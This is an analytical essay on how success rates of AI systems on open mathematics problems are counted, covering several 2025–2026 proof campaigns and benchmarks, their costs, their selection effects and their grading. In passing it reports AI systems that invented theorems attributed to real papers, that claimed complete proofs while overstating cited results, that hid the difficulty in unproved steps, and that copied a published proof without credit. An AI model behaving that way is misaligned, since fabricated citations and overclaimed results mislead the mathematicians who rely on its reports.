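Dividing seven problems by 353 statements would mix two units. Two problems have at least two statements each, so the 353 statements cover at most 351 problems, and the rate per problem is at least 2.0%. If they covered only 280 problems, the rate would be 2.5% again. The stricter rows have a similar difficulty, since anyone who excludes variants from the successes should also exclude them from the 353 statements.

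Which row to use depends on the reader's purpose. A laboratory testing how well its agent writes Lean proofs should count statements. A mathematician who wants to know whether one of Erdős's questions is settled should count only the problems where the agent answered every part.

Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches the original question, so experts on the Google DeepMind team compared the two for each solved Erdős problem. A mismatch can still arise when the original is unclear, as it was for problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The agent solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green said he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked. Depending on the counting rule, this is one success for the agent, one failure followed by an assisted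 success, or two solved statements.

The same agent did better on other lists. It proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or 8.9%. Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean, and mathematicians reviewed the solved ones to confirm that the translations were correct and the results were new. Any mistranslated conjectures that went unsolved still count in the denominator, so the rate on correctly translated conjectures may be higher. The agent also solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, but with so few problems the exact confidence interval runs from 7% to 93%.

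These differences make it unwise to compare the 2.5% with Aletheia's 0.7%. People had to write a problem in Lean before it could enter the second campaign, and they may have started with those simplest to state. Aletheia had presumably tried most of the seven problems in December, and none of them is among its 13. The later agent used a different model, method and budget, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered.

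### The cost of the failures

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of running the model at a few hundred dollars per problem. According to *h1* (2026), a paper about another agent that writes Lean proofs, these figures cover only successful runs and leave out AlphaProof. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solved statements. The real figure is probably higher, because the unsuccessful searches ran to the limit.

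*h1* also reports cost conditional on success, and its results show a weakness of that measure. All 16 runs of the h1 agent on problem 125 ended in timeout errors, so the measure is undefined for that problem even though the runs cost money.

The Google DeepMind team also tested simpler agents on the nine solved statements. The most basic one, which has neither AlphaProof nor the shared pool, solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest, so the extra components were not essential for these nine. But the test covered only statements the full agent had already solved, so it can't show how the two agents compare overall. The same limit applies to Fable's attempt at OpenAI's ten solved problems.

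The team examined a random sample of the unsolved problems and found that the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when prompted not to. In several other cases it relied on made-up results that it attributed to the literature. Lean rejected all of these proofs, but a referee reading the same arguments in English might have needed days to notice the gap.

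### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, the source of the rough 9% and 6% rates given earlier, was much larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, or families.

The 9% figure (9.3% before rounding) comes from dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems, but a family can contain more than one problem. One family, for example, covers both the Courtade–Kumar and the Hellinger conjectures. Using the 722 manuscripts instead would give 18%, which is even less meaningful because several manuscripts can concern one problem.

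The unit of counting also affects comparisons between fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 40 families containing 73 manuscripts in theoretical computer science, and 37 families containing 50 manuscripts in combinatorics. The family counts suggest that the model did about equally well in both fields, but the manuscript count is 46% higher in theoretical computer science.

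Many of the families are not full solutions either. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes the 372 as results that resolve a problem or make substantial progress on it. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed 63% as full solutions and reported special cases for another 27%. One family shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ in colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven colours are enough, so the minimum is six or seven, but which of the two is still an open problem.

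Partial results can be very valuable. OpenAI's model did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had proved what the model did about it would get "an instant Fields Medal". Counting only full solutions would treat that result as a failure and rank it below a full solution to a much less important problem.

### Which proofs have been checked

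Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete formal proof in Lean. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026), a French article published two days after the release, gives the figure as 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Since 42% of 372 is about 156, the two sources probably describe nearly the same set of proofs. Someone could truthfully report that Lean had verified two fifths of the release or less than a quarter of it, depending on whether they counted results or manuscripts.

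Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned in notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Because one known mistake led to all three withdrawals, the manuscripts can't be treated as 722 independent tests of the model. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

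The withdrawals and repairs together affected 2.4% of the manuscripts. People had found these problems within four days, when they could have read only a small part of the collection closely, so the figure is not an estimate of how many manuscripts contain errors.

### What the release says about a success rate

*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's announcement accompanying the manuscripts, says that the company's public repository includes statistics on the number of attempted problems. The announcement does not explain how OpenAI chose the problems, how many attempts the model made at each, or whether anyone searched for earlier solutions.

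The choice of problems could greatly affect the success rate. Leech and colleagues note that the 9.3% is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so OpenAI probably used a harder list or counted differently.

They also report that the release has apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems placed highest in an AI-made ranking. That is 18% of a list OpenAI did not draw up, about twice the overall rate of 9.3%. The most prominent problems are probably not the easiest, so the model may have made more attempts at them. OpenAI may also have left ranked problems that looked hopeless off its own list, in which case 18% underestimates the rate on the ranked problems it tried. An account of how OpenAI chose its problems and divided its attempts among them would help to explain the difference.

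OpenAI described the successful runs. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This is important evidence that human hints and huge teams of agents were usually unnecessary. But like "one shot" in the unit distance case, the description leaves out any failed attempts with the same prompt. Leech and colleagues add that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning.

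These disclosures allow rough bounds on the problem-level rate, using the method for missing verdicts described earlier. If each family concerns exactly one of the 4,000 problems, and all of the about 234 claimed full solutions are correct and new, the rate is 5.9%.

For the lower bound, suppose that every result without a formal proof is wrong. About 234 families claim a full solution and about 156 have a formal proof. These add up to 390, but there are only 372 families, so at least about 18 must have both. If their Lean statements are faithful, the rate is at least 0.5%. This bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that OpenAI formalised nearly all its partial results first and that none of the other full solutions is right. If all 156 formal proofs were of full solutions, the lower bound would be 3.9%. A table showing which full solutions have formal proofs would narrow the range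 without further checking.

Both bounds concern only what OpenAI published. If it held back correct proofs that nobody had yet checked, the true rate could be higher than 5.9%.

The single-attempt rate is much less certain. If the model tried each problem once, the single-attempt rate equals the problem-level rate of 5.9%. If it tried each problem ten times and succeeded only once on each problem it solved, the single-attempt rate is 0.6%.

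OpenAI said that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. As with the costs reported for the earlier campaigns, OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether this includes the failures. If it does, three hours for each of the 372 results gives a total of about 1,100 hours, or only about 17 minutes for each of the 4,000 problems. That seems too little for problems this difficult, so the three hours probably cover only the successful runs.

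If the failures also took three hours each, with one attempt per problem, the whole campaign would have used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each of the 372 results and 51 hours for each claimed full solution. Each result would have cost between about $1,000 and $11,000. Even $11,000 is cheap for a solution to a major open problem, but it is about ten times the cost a reader would infer from the three hours.

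### The three campaigns compared

All three teams stated how many problems or statements they tried, which most announcements omit. The Google DeepMind teams also explained how they drew up their lists, while OpenAI gave more information about cost than Feng and colleagues did.

| | Aletheia, December 2025 | Formal proof search, May 2026 | OpenAI's release, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tried | 700 problems | 353 formal statements | About 4,000 problems |
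| Choice of problems | All those marked open on Bloom's website | All Erdős statements in a public Lean repository | Not explained in the announcement |
| Attempts | One final response per problem in the published counts | One search of up to 3,000 episodes, and more for two reworded statements | Not stated in the announcement; most results came from a single prompt |
| Reported successes | 13 problems, of which 5 apparently new | 9 statements from 7 problems | 372 families, of which about 234 claimed as full solutions |
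| Check on the proofs | Mathematicians graded 200 of the 212 responses that passed the verifier | Lean checked every proof, and experts checked the solved statements | Lean checked about 42% of the families |
| Known errors | 137 wrong responses | Two statements with ambiguous wording | 3 manuscripts withdrawn and 14 repaired by 10 October |
| Information on failures | Counts at every stage | Common faults in a random sample | Total number of problems tried |
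| Cost | Not given | A few hundred dollars per solved problem, without AlphaProof | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, probably without failures |

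## Unpublished problems set in advance and graded by referees

In all three campaigns, the company that built the system also ran it and decided what to publish. For First Proof's second and third batches, in June and October 2026, outside mathematicians did both jobs. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers had found some solutions from the first batch nearly impossible to check, and had found it hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done. They set up a nonprofit foundation and turned the experiment into a formal benchmark.

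### How the rules remove selection

*First Proof Second Batch* describes the June test. As in the first batch, the questions came from mathematicians' own unpublished research, this time with proofs of up to eight pages. No solution was online, so a system could not pass by literature retrieval alone. The organisers fixed the list of ten problems before any system started, so nobody could drop the failures afterwards. The contributors also recorded in advance how hard and novel they thought each problem was, which made it difficult to decide later that the solved ones had been easy.

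The organisers then ran every system themselves. They gave each system the ten problems in a file, and it had 24 hours to return its solutions without further human contact. Its developers could not give it hints or choose the best of several answers. A harness could still call its models any number of times, but it had to select one answer per problem by itself. Because each system made one attempt at each problem, its single-attempt rate and its problem-level rate are the same.

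Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced each one, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The organisers combined these ratings into a single verdict, and the top two grades count as a pass. When a proof contained an error, the referees considered the revisions minor if they would not need to check a specialist's correction.

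The organisers published the problems, the solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the costs, so anyone can read the failures. On problem 4, in geometry, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such statement. On problem 5, about an equation with random noise, the model claimed a complete proof but overstated a known result it cited. The organisers think a non-expert would have struggled to find that error.

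A pass covers only the mathematics, because the organisers told referees not to fail a correct, comprehensible proof for bad citations. Three systems passed problem 2 by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof about paper Möbius bands. Some of them copied his phrasing and even his labels without crediting him for the argument. The organisers wrote that a person who submitted such a solution would have faced a plagiarism complaint. The number of solutions a journal could print unchanged is probably much lower than the number of passes.

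### Seven problems solved, but not by one system

The four systems returned 39 solutions, of which 17 passed.

| System | Main model | Passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 returned | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | No outside harness | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
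| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system, and no single system solved all seven. Only ProofCouncil passed problems 3 and 5, but it returned nothing for problem 6, which UCLA's harness and ChatGPT both solved. The cheapest way to get all seven would have been to run both ProofCouncil and ChatGPT, for about $3,300. The user would then have had to read 19 solutions, 11 of them correct.

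If the four systems had succeeded independently, each at its own rate, together they would have solved about nine of the ten problems. They solved fewer because they tended to succeed on the same ones. UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT, at 41 times the cost, and Momus passed only problem 7, which every system solved. A technical fault may have lowered Momus's score, since its developers reported signs that at least four of its calls had gone wrong.

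These costs include the failures, unlike most of the costs that companies have reported. ProofCouncil spent $1,945, or 61% of its total, on the three problems for which it returned a failing solution. Counting only the money spent on the six solved problems would lower the cost per solution from $531 to $207.

Published counts of the June results differ. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gave the best system six out of ten, in line with the organisers' verdicts. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave it "six or seven" and ChatGPT "four to five". Howlett explained that some answers were on the edge of the passing grade. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine new problems and OpenAI's model seven, each two more than in the previous batch, which implies scores of seven and five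 in June.

Problem 6 probably accounts for much of the difference. ProofCouncil returned nothing for it because OpenAI's servers kept producing errors until the harness ran out of time. The organisers think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top grade, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. However, they obtained ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 on a separate retry. A strict reading of the rules would therefore give ProofCouncil six and ChatGPT four, and a lenient reading seven and five. The published verdicts, six and five, combine the strict count for ProofCouncil with the lenient count for ChatGPT.

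### The third batch and its negative marks

In October the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which received only a prompt, and four harnesses. The harnesses included Siege, from Anthropic, and Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run.

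The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as a correct solution, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, a paper by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) about a harness called Ansatz. Jiang and colleagues explain in their earlier survey of AI and formal mathematics that a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero.

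| System | Main models | Solutions submitted | Correct | Share of submissions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No outside harness | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Negative marks for wrong proofs reward a system for judging its own proofs accurately. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1, and no answer 0. A system that gives its proof a 40% chance of being correct should expect to score −0.2 by submitting it, so it does better to return nothing. If it follows this policy on many problems, it will hold back some correct proofs and solve fewer problems, but a larger share of the proofs it submits will be correct.

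Siege withheld five answers, so it could have solved from three to eight problems if the rules had required it to answer all ten. It ranks below MerLean by number of problems solved but above it by the share of submissions that were correct. A mathematician who has to check every proof herself might reasonably prefer Siege, but a laboratory with a good automatic checker would want all ten answers.

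The June rules had no such incentive. On problem 4, ProofCouncil made some progress and clearly acknowledged that it had not proved the result, while ChatGPT relied on its invented theorem. The referees rejected both answers. Under the October rules, ProofCouncil's answer would presumably have scored zero and ChatGPT's less than zero.

ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, or about $5 per correct solution. For the price of one ProofCouncil run, a user could have run Astra on all ten problems about 52 times. Those runs might have produced correct proofs for more than seven of the problems, but the user would still have had to find those proofs among the wrong ones. A harness doesn't always help. MerLean used Astra as one of its two models and solved three fewer problems than Astra did with only a prompt.

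Between them, the systems solved all ten problems, so the union score was ten out of ten. Two systems were enough to reach it, because Astra solved the one problem that ProofCouncil missed.

### What ten problems can show

Astra's seven out of ten gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93% for its true success rate on similar problems. ProofCouncil's nine out of ten gives an interval of 56% to nearly 100%, and Humanize's zero gives 0% to 31%.

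These intervals are wide enough to leave some of the ranking in doubt. ProofCouncil and Astra worked on the same ten problems and got different results on only four, with ProofCouncil doing better on three. Four tosses of a fair coin would split 3–1 or more unevenly 10 times in 16. This batch alone is therefore weak evidence that ProofCouncil beats its own base model, although the June results also favour ProofCouncil.

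Humanize's failure is much harder to attribute to chance. Its run cost about $2,000, more than ProofCouncil's, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. But Humanize used a different harness as well as a different model from the other entries, so its score does not measure Kimi K3 alone.

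OpenAI's entry solved five problems in June and seven in October. If it had had a 60% chance of solving each problem in both batches, its scores would still have differed by two or more about half the time. There is plenty of other evidence that the models improved over the summer, but these two scores add little to it. They could also understate the improvement, because the longer limit on proofs allowed harder problems into the third batch.

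Combining the batches would give 12 out of 20 and a narrower interval, from 36% to 81%, but that figure would describe neither ChatGPT 5.5 Pro nor GPT-6 Astra. The problems and the definition of a pass also changed between batches. A pass was an editorial verdict based on four grades in June and an average score in October, when there was also a penalty for wrong proofs that could affect which answers a system submitted.

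### The selection that remains

The organisers removed selection in reporting, but they still had to choose problems and systems. Before the June test, the contributors tried their candidate problems on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. These models solved none of the ten problems the organisers kept. This screening makes AI look worse than it would on a random sample of research questions, as does taking solved problems off a list.

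The effect of this step was probably small. The organisers discarded only two problems because of what the models found. If they had been kept and ProofCouncil had solved both, its score would have been eight out of 12, or 67%, instead of 60%. The invitation to contributors may have mattered more, because it asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight. Mathematicians would not have sent questions they thought were routine, and nobody counted those questions.

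Screening also makes later progress look faster. The screening models solved none of the ten problems in April, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five about a month later. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was a stronger system and had more time, but some of the difference was due to chance. A problem that a model can solve one time in three has a two-in-three chance of staying in the set after a single screening attempt, and the same model might well solve it on the next try.

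The limit on proof length makes AI look better than it would on research in general, because the limit excludes results that need 50 pages of argument. Using questions that people have already answered has the same effect. The contributors had stated each question precisely and knew that it had a short solution, whereas an open problem may have no short solution or may rest on a false conjecture.

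However, a short proof is not always quick to find. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed problem 6, put four or five months of serious effort into the work behind it, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. No system solved problem 8, although its contributors thought an advanced graduate student could. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. If she is right, the success rate depends heavily on how many of the ten problems are close to published work.

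Only public models could enter, so the results understate the best that AI companies could do. In June, this rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It doesn't bias the results for a mathematician deciding what to pay for, because she can't use the unreleased systems.

Entry was also voluntary. OpenAI was the only large company to take part in June, and a company that expected to do badly could stay away. This would make the average entrant look better than the average public system.

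The small number of problems makes these scores imprecise but doesn't bias them upward or downward. A different ten could have raised or lowered any of the scores by two or three, with the same systems and rules.

### How often referees disagreed

A benchmark graded by people is only as reliable as its graders. The Ansatz paper reproduces every referee's grade from June, and the referees disagreed about whether to pass only one of the 39 solutions, UCLA's answer to problem 7. Two of its three referees passed it, and so did the organisers. If the organisers had sided with the third referee, UCLA would have scored four.

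The referees differed more often over the exact grade. The paper's table shows them doing so on nine of the 39 solutions, although the organisers' summaries have them agreeing on two of those nine. Usually one referee called a proof essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions, which does not affect the count. The referees may have agreed as much as they did partly because they worked in the same place for two days and could ask one another mathematical questions.

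In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) wanted proofs with undisputed verdicts on which to test AI proof checkers. They kept only 16 of the 39 solutions, and three of those 16 were correct. These counts do not by themselves show that the referees disagreed about the other 23, or that fewer than a fifth of the clear cases were correct.

Neither conclusion follows. Barkallah and colleagues first removed every solution from one system because its proofs contained so many errors. Of the remaining 29, they kept only those that every referee rated essentially flawless or every referee failed. The individual grades show that this kept all 13 failures but only three of the 16 passes, since a single request for minor revisions excluded a correct proof. Every referee had approved most of the excluded passes. This selection lowered the share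 of correct solutions from 55% to 19%.

The 16 proofs also allow a comparison between an AI checker and the human referees, who found 24 errors in 13 of the proofs. Barkallah and colleagues propose a method in which a model breaks a proof into small self-contained steps and checks each one separately. Using GPT-5.5, the method found 66% of these errors in one run and 71% after repeated runs. In a single run, 77% of its objections matched an error the referees had found. The method is useful alongside referees, but a team that used it in their place would miss about three errors in ten.

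### The same problems without the organisers

In September 2026, three months after First Proof published the second batch and its solutions, Jiang and colleagues ran Ansatz on the same problems and reported that it passed all ten. Their group at UCLA overlaps with the team behind UCLA's June entry, which passed five. The paper's main chart places Ansatz's score of ten next to the scores the referees gave in June.

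Ansatz reached ten passes in stages. During a first pass with a limit of about six hours, the system's own AI verifier accepted full solutions to eight problems. The team then let the system continue on the other two without a time limit. An operator also made it take advice on its overall approach to problem 4, after which the verifier accepted a ninth solution. The system still had only a partial answer to problem 3, and the team counted that as the tenth pass.

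There is some case for counting that partial answer, because the contributors of Problem 3, which asks for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, could not answer it completely either. ProofCouncil's answer, which passed in June, was also partial, but three specialists had read it and decided that it deserved to pass. No specialist did the same for Ansatz's answer.

The first-pass score of eight is the closest to what the June rules would have measured, because it involved no extra time or intervention. But we can't conclude from it that Ansatz beat ProofCouncil by two problems. Ansatz used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the work, and its developers could also have learned from the published problems and referee reports while designing it. They prevented copying during a run by blocking web access and keeping the answers out of the sessions that searched for proofs, but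 the model could still have seen the solutions in training if its training data ran past June.

The larger difference is who judged the proofs. Besides the verifier, the team used separate grading sessions to compare Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers and with summaries of the referees' reports. For a yes-or-no question such as problem 7, this can at least expose a wrong answer. Problem 4, however, gives the inequality and asks for a proof, so a faulty proof has the same conclusion as a correct one. No system had made substantial progress on this problem in June, so a correct proof from Ansatz would be impressive, and a specialist's report on its proof would be worth more than the other nine verdicts together.

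The team's own experiments show how much the results depend on who checks them. In one variant of Ansatz, the AI workers reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected only three of 831. A fresh AI verifier then re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. As a result, one of the seven problems that this variant had apparently solved no longer counted as solved. The main version used a separate verifier from the start, so its results should be more reliable, but nobody has measured how many wrong proofs that verifier accepts.

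Ansatz also used far more computation than a single organiser-run entry. It recorded 922 million tokens on the second batch, roughly 15 times as many as UCLA's harness in June, though the two counts may treat repeated text differently. Almost two thirds of the tokens went on problems 3 and 4, which the team had continued after the first pass.

On the third batch, Ansatz's verifier accepted solutions to nine of the ten problems. ProofCouncil had solved the same nine, which is some evidence that the verifier does not accept everything. Ansatz used about 83 million tokens on the remaining problem, which was about geodesics, more than on any other in the batch. No expert has graded any of the nine solutions.

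## Open problems set in advance and checked by computer

A test that accepts only formal proofs needs no referees, so anyone can run a new system on the same problems. The test can also include unsolved problems, because Lean can check a proof without a model answer. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős this way in August 2026.

The test consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the 652 Erdős problems then open on his website. He chose only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A system passes by submitting a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation, 72 hours of working time and no human help. It can run programs and search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it can't use the internet. A program called Comparator checks that the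 submission proves exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, so a system can't pass by changing a definition or assuming the result as an axiom.

### Two resolutions in 68 attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models on 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, resolved none. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.4% to 10.2% for Astra and 0% to 5.3% for each of the others. These scores alone don't establish that Astra is better. Only two conjectures separate it from each of the other models, and if two models were equally good, the same one would win both half the time.

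Later attempts make luck a much less likely explanation. Epoch AI reports that Astra resolved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, for less than $300 each time. The other four models each failed at both. A model with an 80% chance on each problem would fail at both only 4% of the time, so the others are probably much less reliable than Astra on these problems.

### A mistake in the budget

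Astra's score was nearly 4%. OpenAI had not published the model's prices when the test ran, so the harness calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that the harness stopped at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572.

With this larger budget, Astra also disproved problem 1, at a real cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and counted only resolutions that cost $300 or less. This excluded problem 1 and left problems 74 ($218) and 126 ($247). The failures needed no correction, because an attempt that failed with $550 would also have failed with $300.

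A remaining flaw is that the harness showed Astra the wrong balance. When Astra had spent $300, the display showed about $140 left, so Astra was working to a larger budget than the one that counted. With the correct balance, it might have worked faster and finished problem 1 in time, or it might have abandoned one of the other two problems. The first change would have raised the score by half, and the second would have lowered it by half.

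Adamczewski and Bloom published the costs, so readers can calculate that the score was 2 out of 68 at $300 per attempt and 3 out of 68 (4.4%) at about $550.

### What repeated attempts say about difficulty

Epoch AI made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures (7.4%) at least once. This is not a benchmark score, because the budgets and the number of attempts varied.

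| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Trees in graphs (the Erdős–Sós conjecture) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
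| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Various | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | |

The remaining seven conjectures had fewer than two completed attempts each. For the 61 in the table, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts (7.3%), well above the 3% in the benchmark run. The rate is higher partly because some attempts were allowed to spend more money, and partly because problem 74, which Astra always solves, got six attempts while most others got about three. Weighting each conjecture equally lowers the average to 5.2%.

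Astra seems to resolve two of the conjectures almost every time and three some of the time, while its chance on most of the others is small or zero. If all 61 conjectures had been equally hard, with a 7.3% chance per attempt, Astra would have resolved about 13 of them, most only once. The chance of six successes in six attempts at any given conjecture would have been about one in seven million.

Repeated attempts at the same conjecture add little here, according to the correction that Bay and Yearick borrowed from survey research. The estimated correlation between two such attempts is about 0.67, so any number of attempts at one conjecture counts for no more than about 1.5 attempts at different ones. The estimate is rough because it depends mostly on problems 74 and 126.

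Astra may be able to resolve some of the 56 conjectures on which it had no successes. If it resolves a conjecture one time in three, it has a 30% chance of failing all three attempts. Problems 548 and 571 may be of this kind, and if so Epoch AI probably missed about one more like them. If the chance of success is 5% per attempt, Astra fails all three attempts 86% of the time, so about six such conjectures would be missed for every one found. The 172 failures limit how many of these there can be. If 20 of the 56 had a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of seeing no success on any of them would be only about 4%.

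After a first look at the repeated solutions, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A system has more ways to succeed when several arguments work, which may be why Astra never failed at these two problems.

The proofs of problem 126 also differ in strength. The problem concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of *n* numbers. Erdős wanted a proof that the smallest possible number of such primes grows faster than log *n*. Astra showed that it grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1/8, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the run. The benchmark gives these results equal credit, although a mathematician would much prefer the one with power 1/2.

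### Cost per success with the failures counted

The cheapest successful attempt at each of the five resolved conjectures cost $317 on average. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or at least $44,000 per resolved conjecture, about 140 times as much. The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $4,600, so about 98% of the money went to failed attempts.

The five solutions cost $317 each if only the successful attempts are counted. Nearly all of the total cost went to unsuccessful attempts, because no one knew in advance which conjectures would be solved or which attempts would succeed. OpenAI's price for its ten August results also excludes spending on any problems the model failed to solve.

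The benchmark run cost less per success than the extra attempts. At the intended limit of $300, 68 attempts cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of the two resolutions. Because of the pricing mistake, the actual total must have been around $36,000 to $38,000 for three resolutions, or between $12,000 and $13,000 each.

The $10,000 figure is as uncertain as the success rate used to calculate it. The average cost per resolution is about $3,000 if Astra's true success rate is 10.2%, the top of the interval, and over $80,000 if it is 0.4%, the bottom.

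Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for solving an important open problem. But that is the expected price per solution on a fresh list of similar problems. Spending another $20,000 on the same list would mostly produce solutions to problems 74 and 126 again. Epoch AI spent about $200,000 beyond the intended cost of the benchmark run and got solutions to three more conjectures, at about $67,000 each. A mathematician who wants to solve one particular conjecture can't count on a solution at any of these prices, because Astra probably has almost no chance of solving it.

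Including failures makes much less difference when a test covers only problems that a system can solve. *h1* reports results on five Erdős problems that its agent and two rival systems had each solved at least once. Single attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. The average cost was $121 counting only spending on attempts that ended in a proof, and $138 counting all spending. The gap is small because the test left out problems that would have used up money without result.

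The same experiment compared spending money on longer attempts with spending it on more attempts. Three separate attempts per problem cost an average of $202, while one longer attempt reached the same success rate for $138. Longer attempts may have helped on FrontierMath Erdős too, since every resolution of problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300. But Epoch AI changed the budget, the harness and the number of attempts together, so its results can't show which mattered most.

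### The problems Bloom could not choose

By August 2026, AI had already solved some problems that would have suited Bloom's list, including the unit distance conjecture. He had to leave them out because they were no longer open. According to Epoch AI, he roughly estimated that there were three to five such problems.

If the removed problems had been kept and Astra had resolved all of them in one attempt each, its score would have been between 7% (5 out of 71) and 10% (7 out of 73). If it had resolved none of them, its score would have stayed just under 3%. The removal may therefore have lowered the score by more than two thirds or hardly changed it.

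The 10% is probably too high, because solving these problems in English is not enough to pass. The first proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines prove a deep theorem that the English proof could cite but that was missing from Lean's standard library. A model that found the same 18-page proof during the benchmark would almost certainly have run out of money before finishing the Lean version, and the attempt would have counted as a failure.

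A Lean-only test also measures the harness that connects the model to Lean. *h1* ran the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, in two harnesses on 100 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition, with a limit of $20 per problem. The model solved 69 in one harness and 18 in the other. In the weaker harness, 42% of the failed compilations stopped because the model had tried to import a library file that did not exist, an error unrelated to its mathematical ability.

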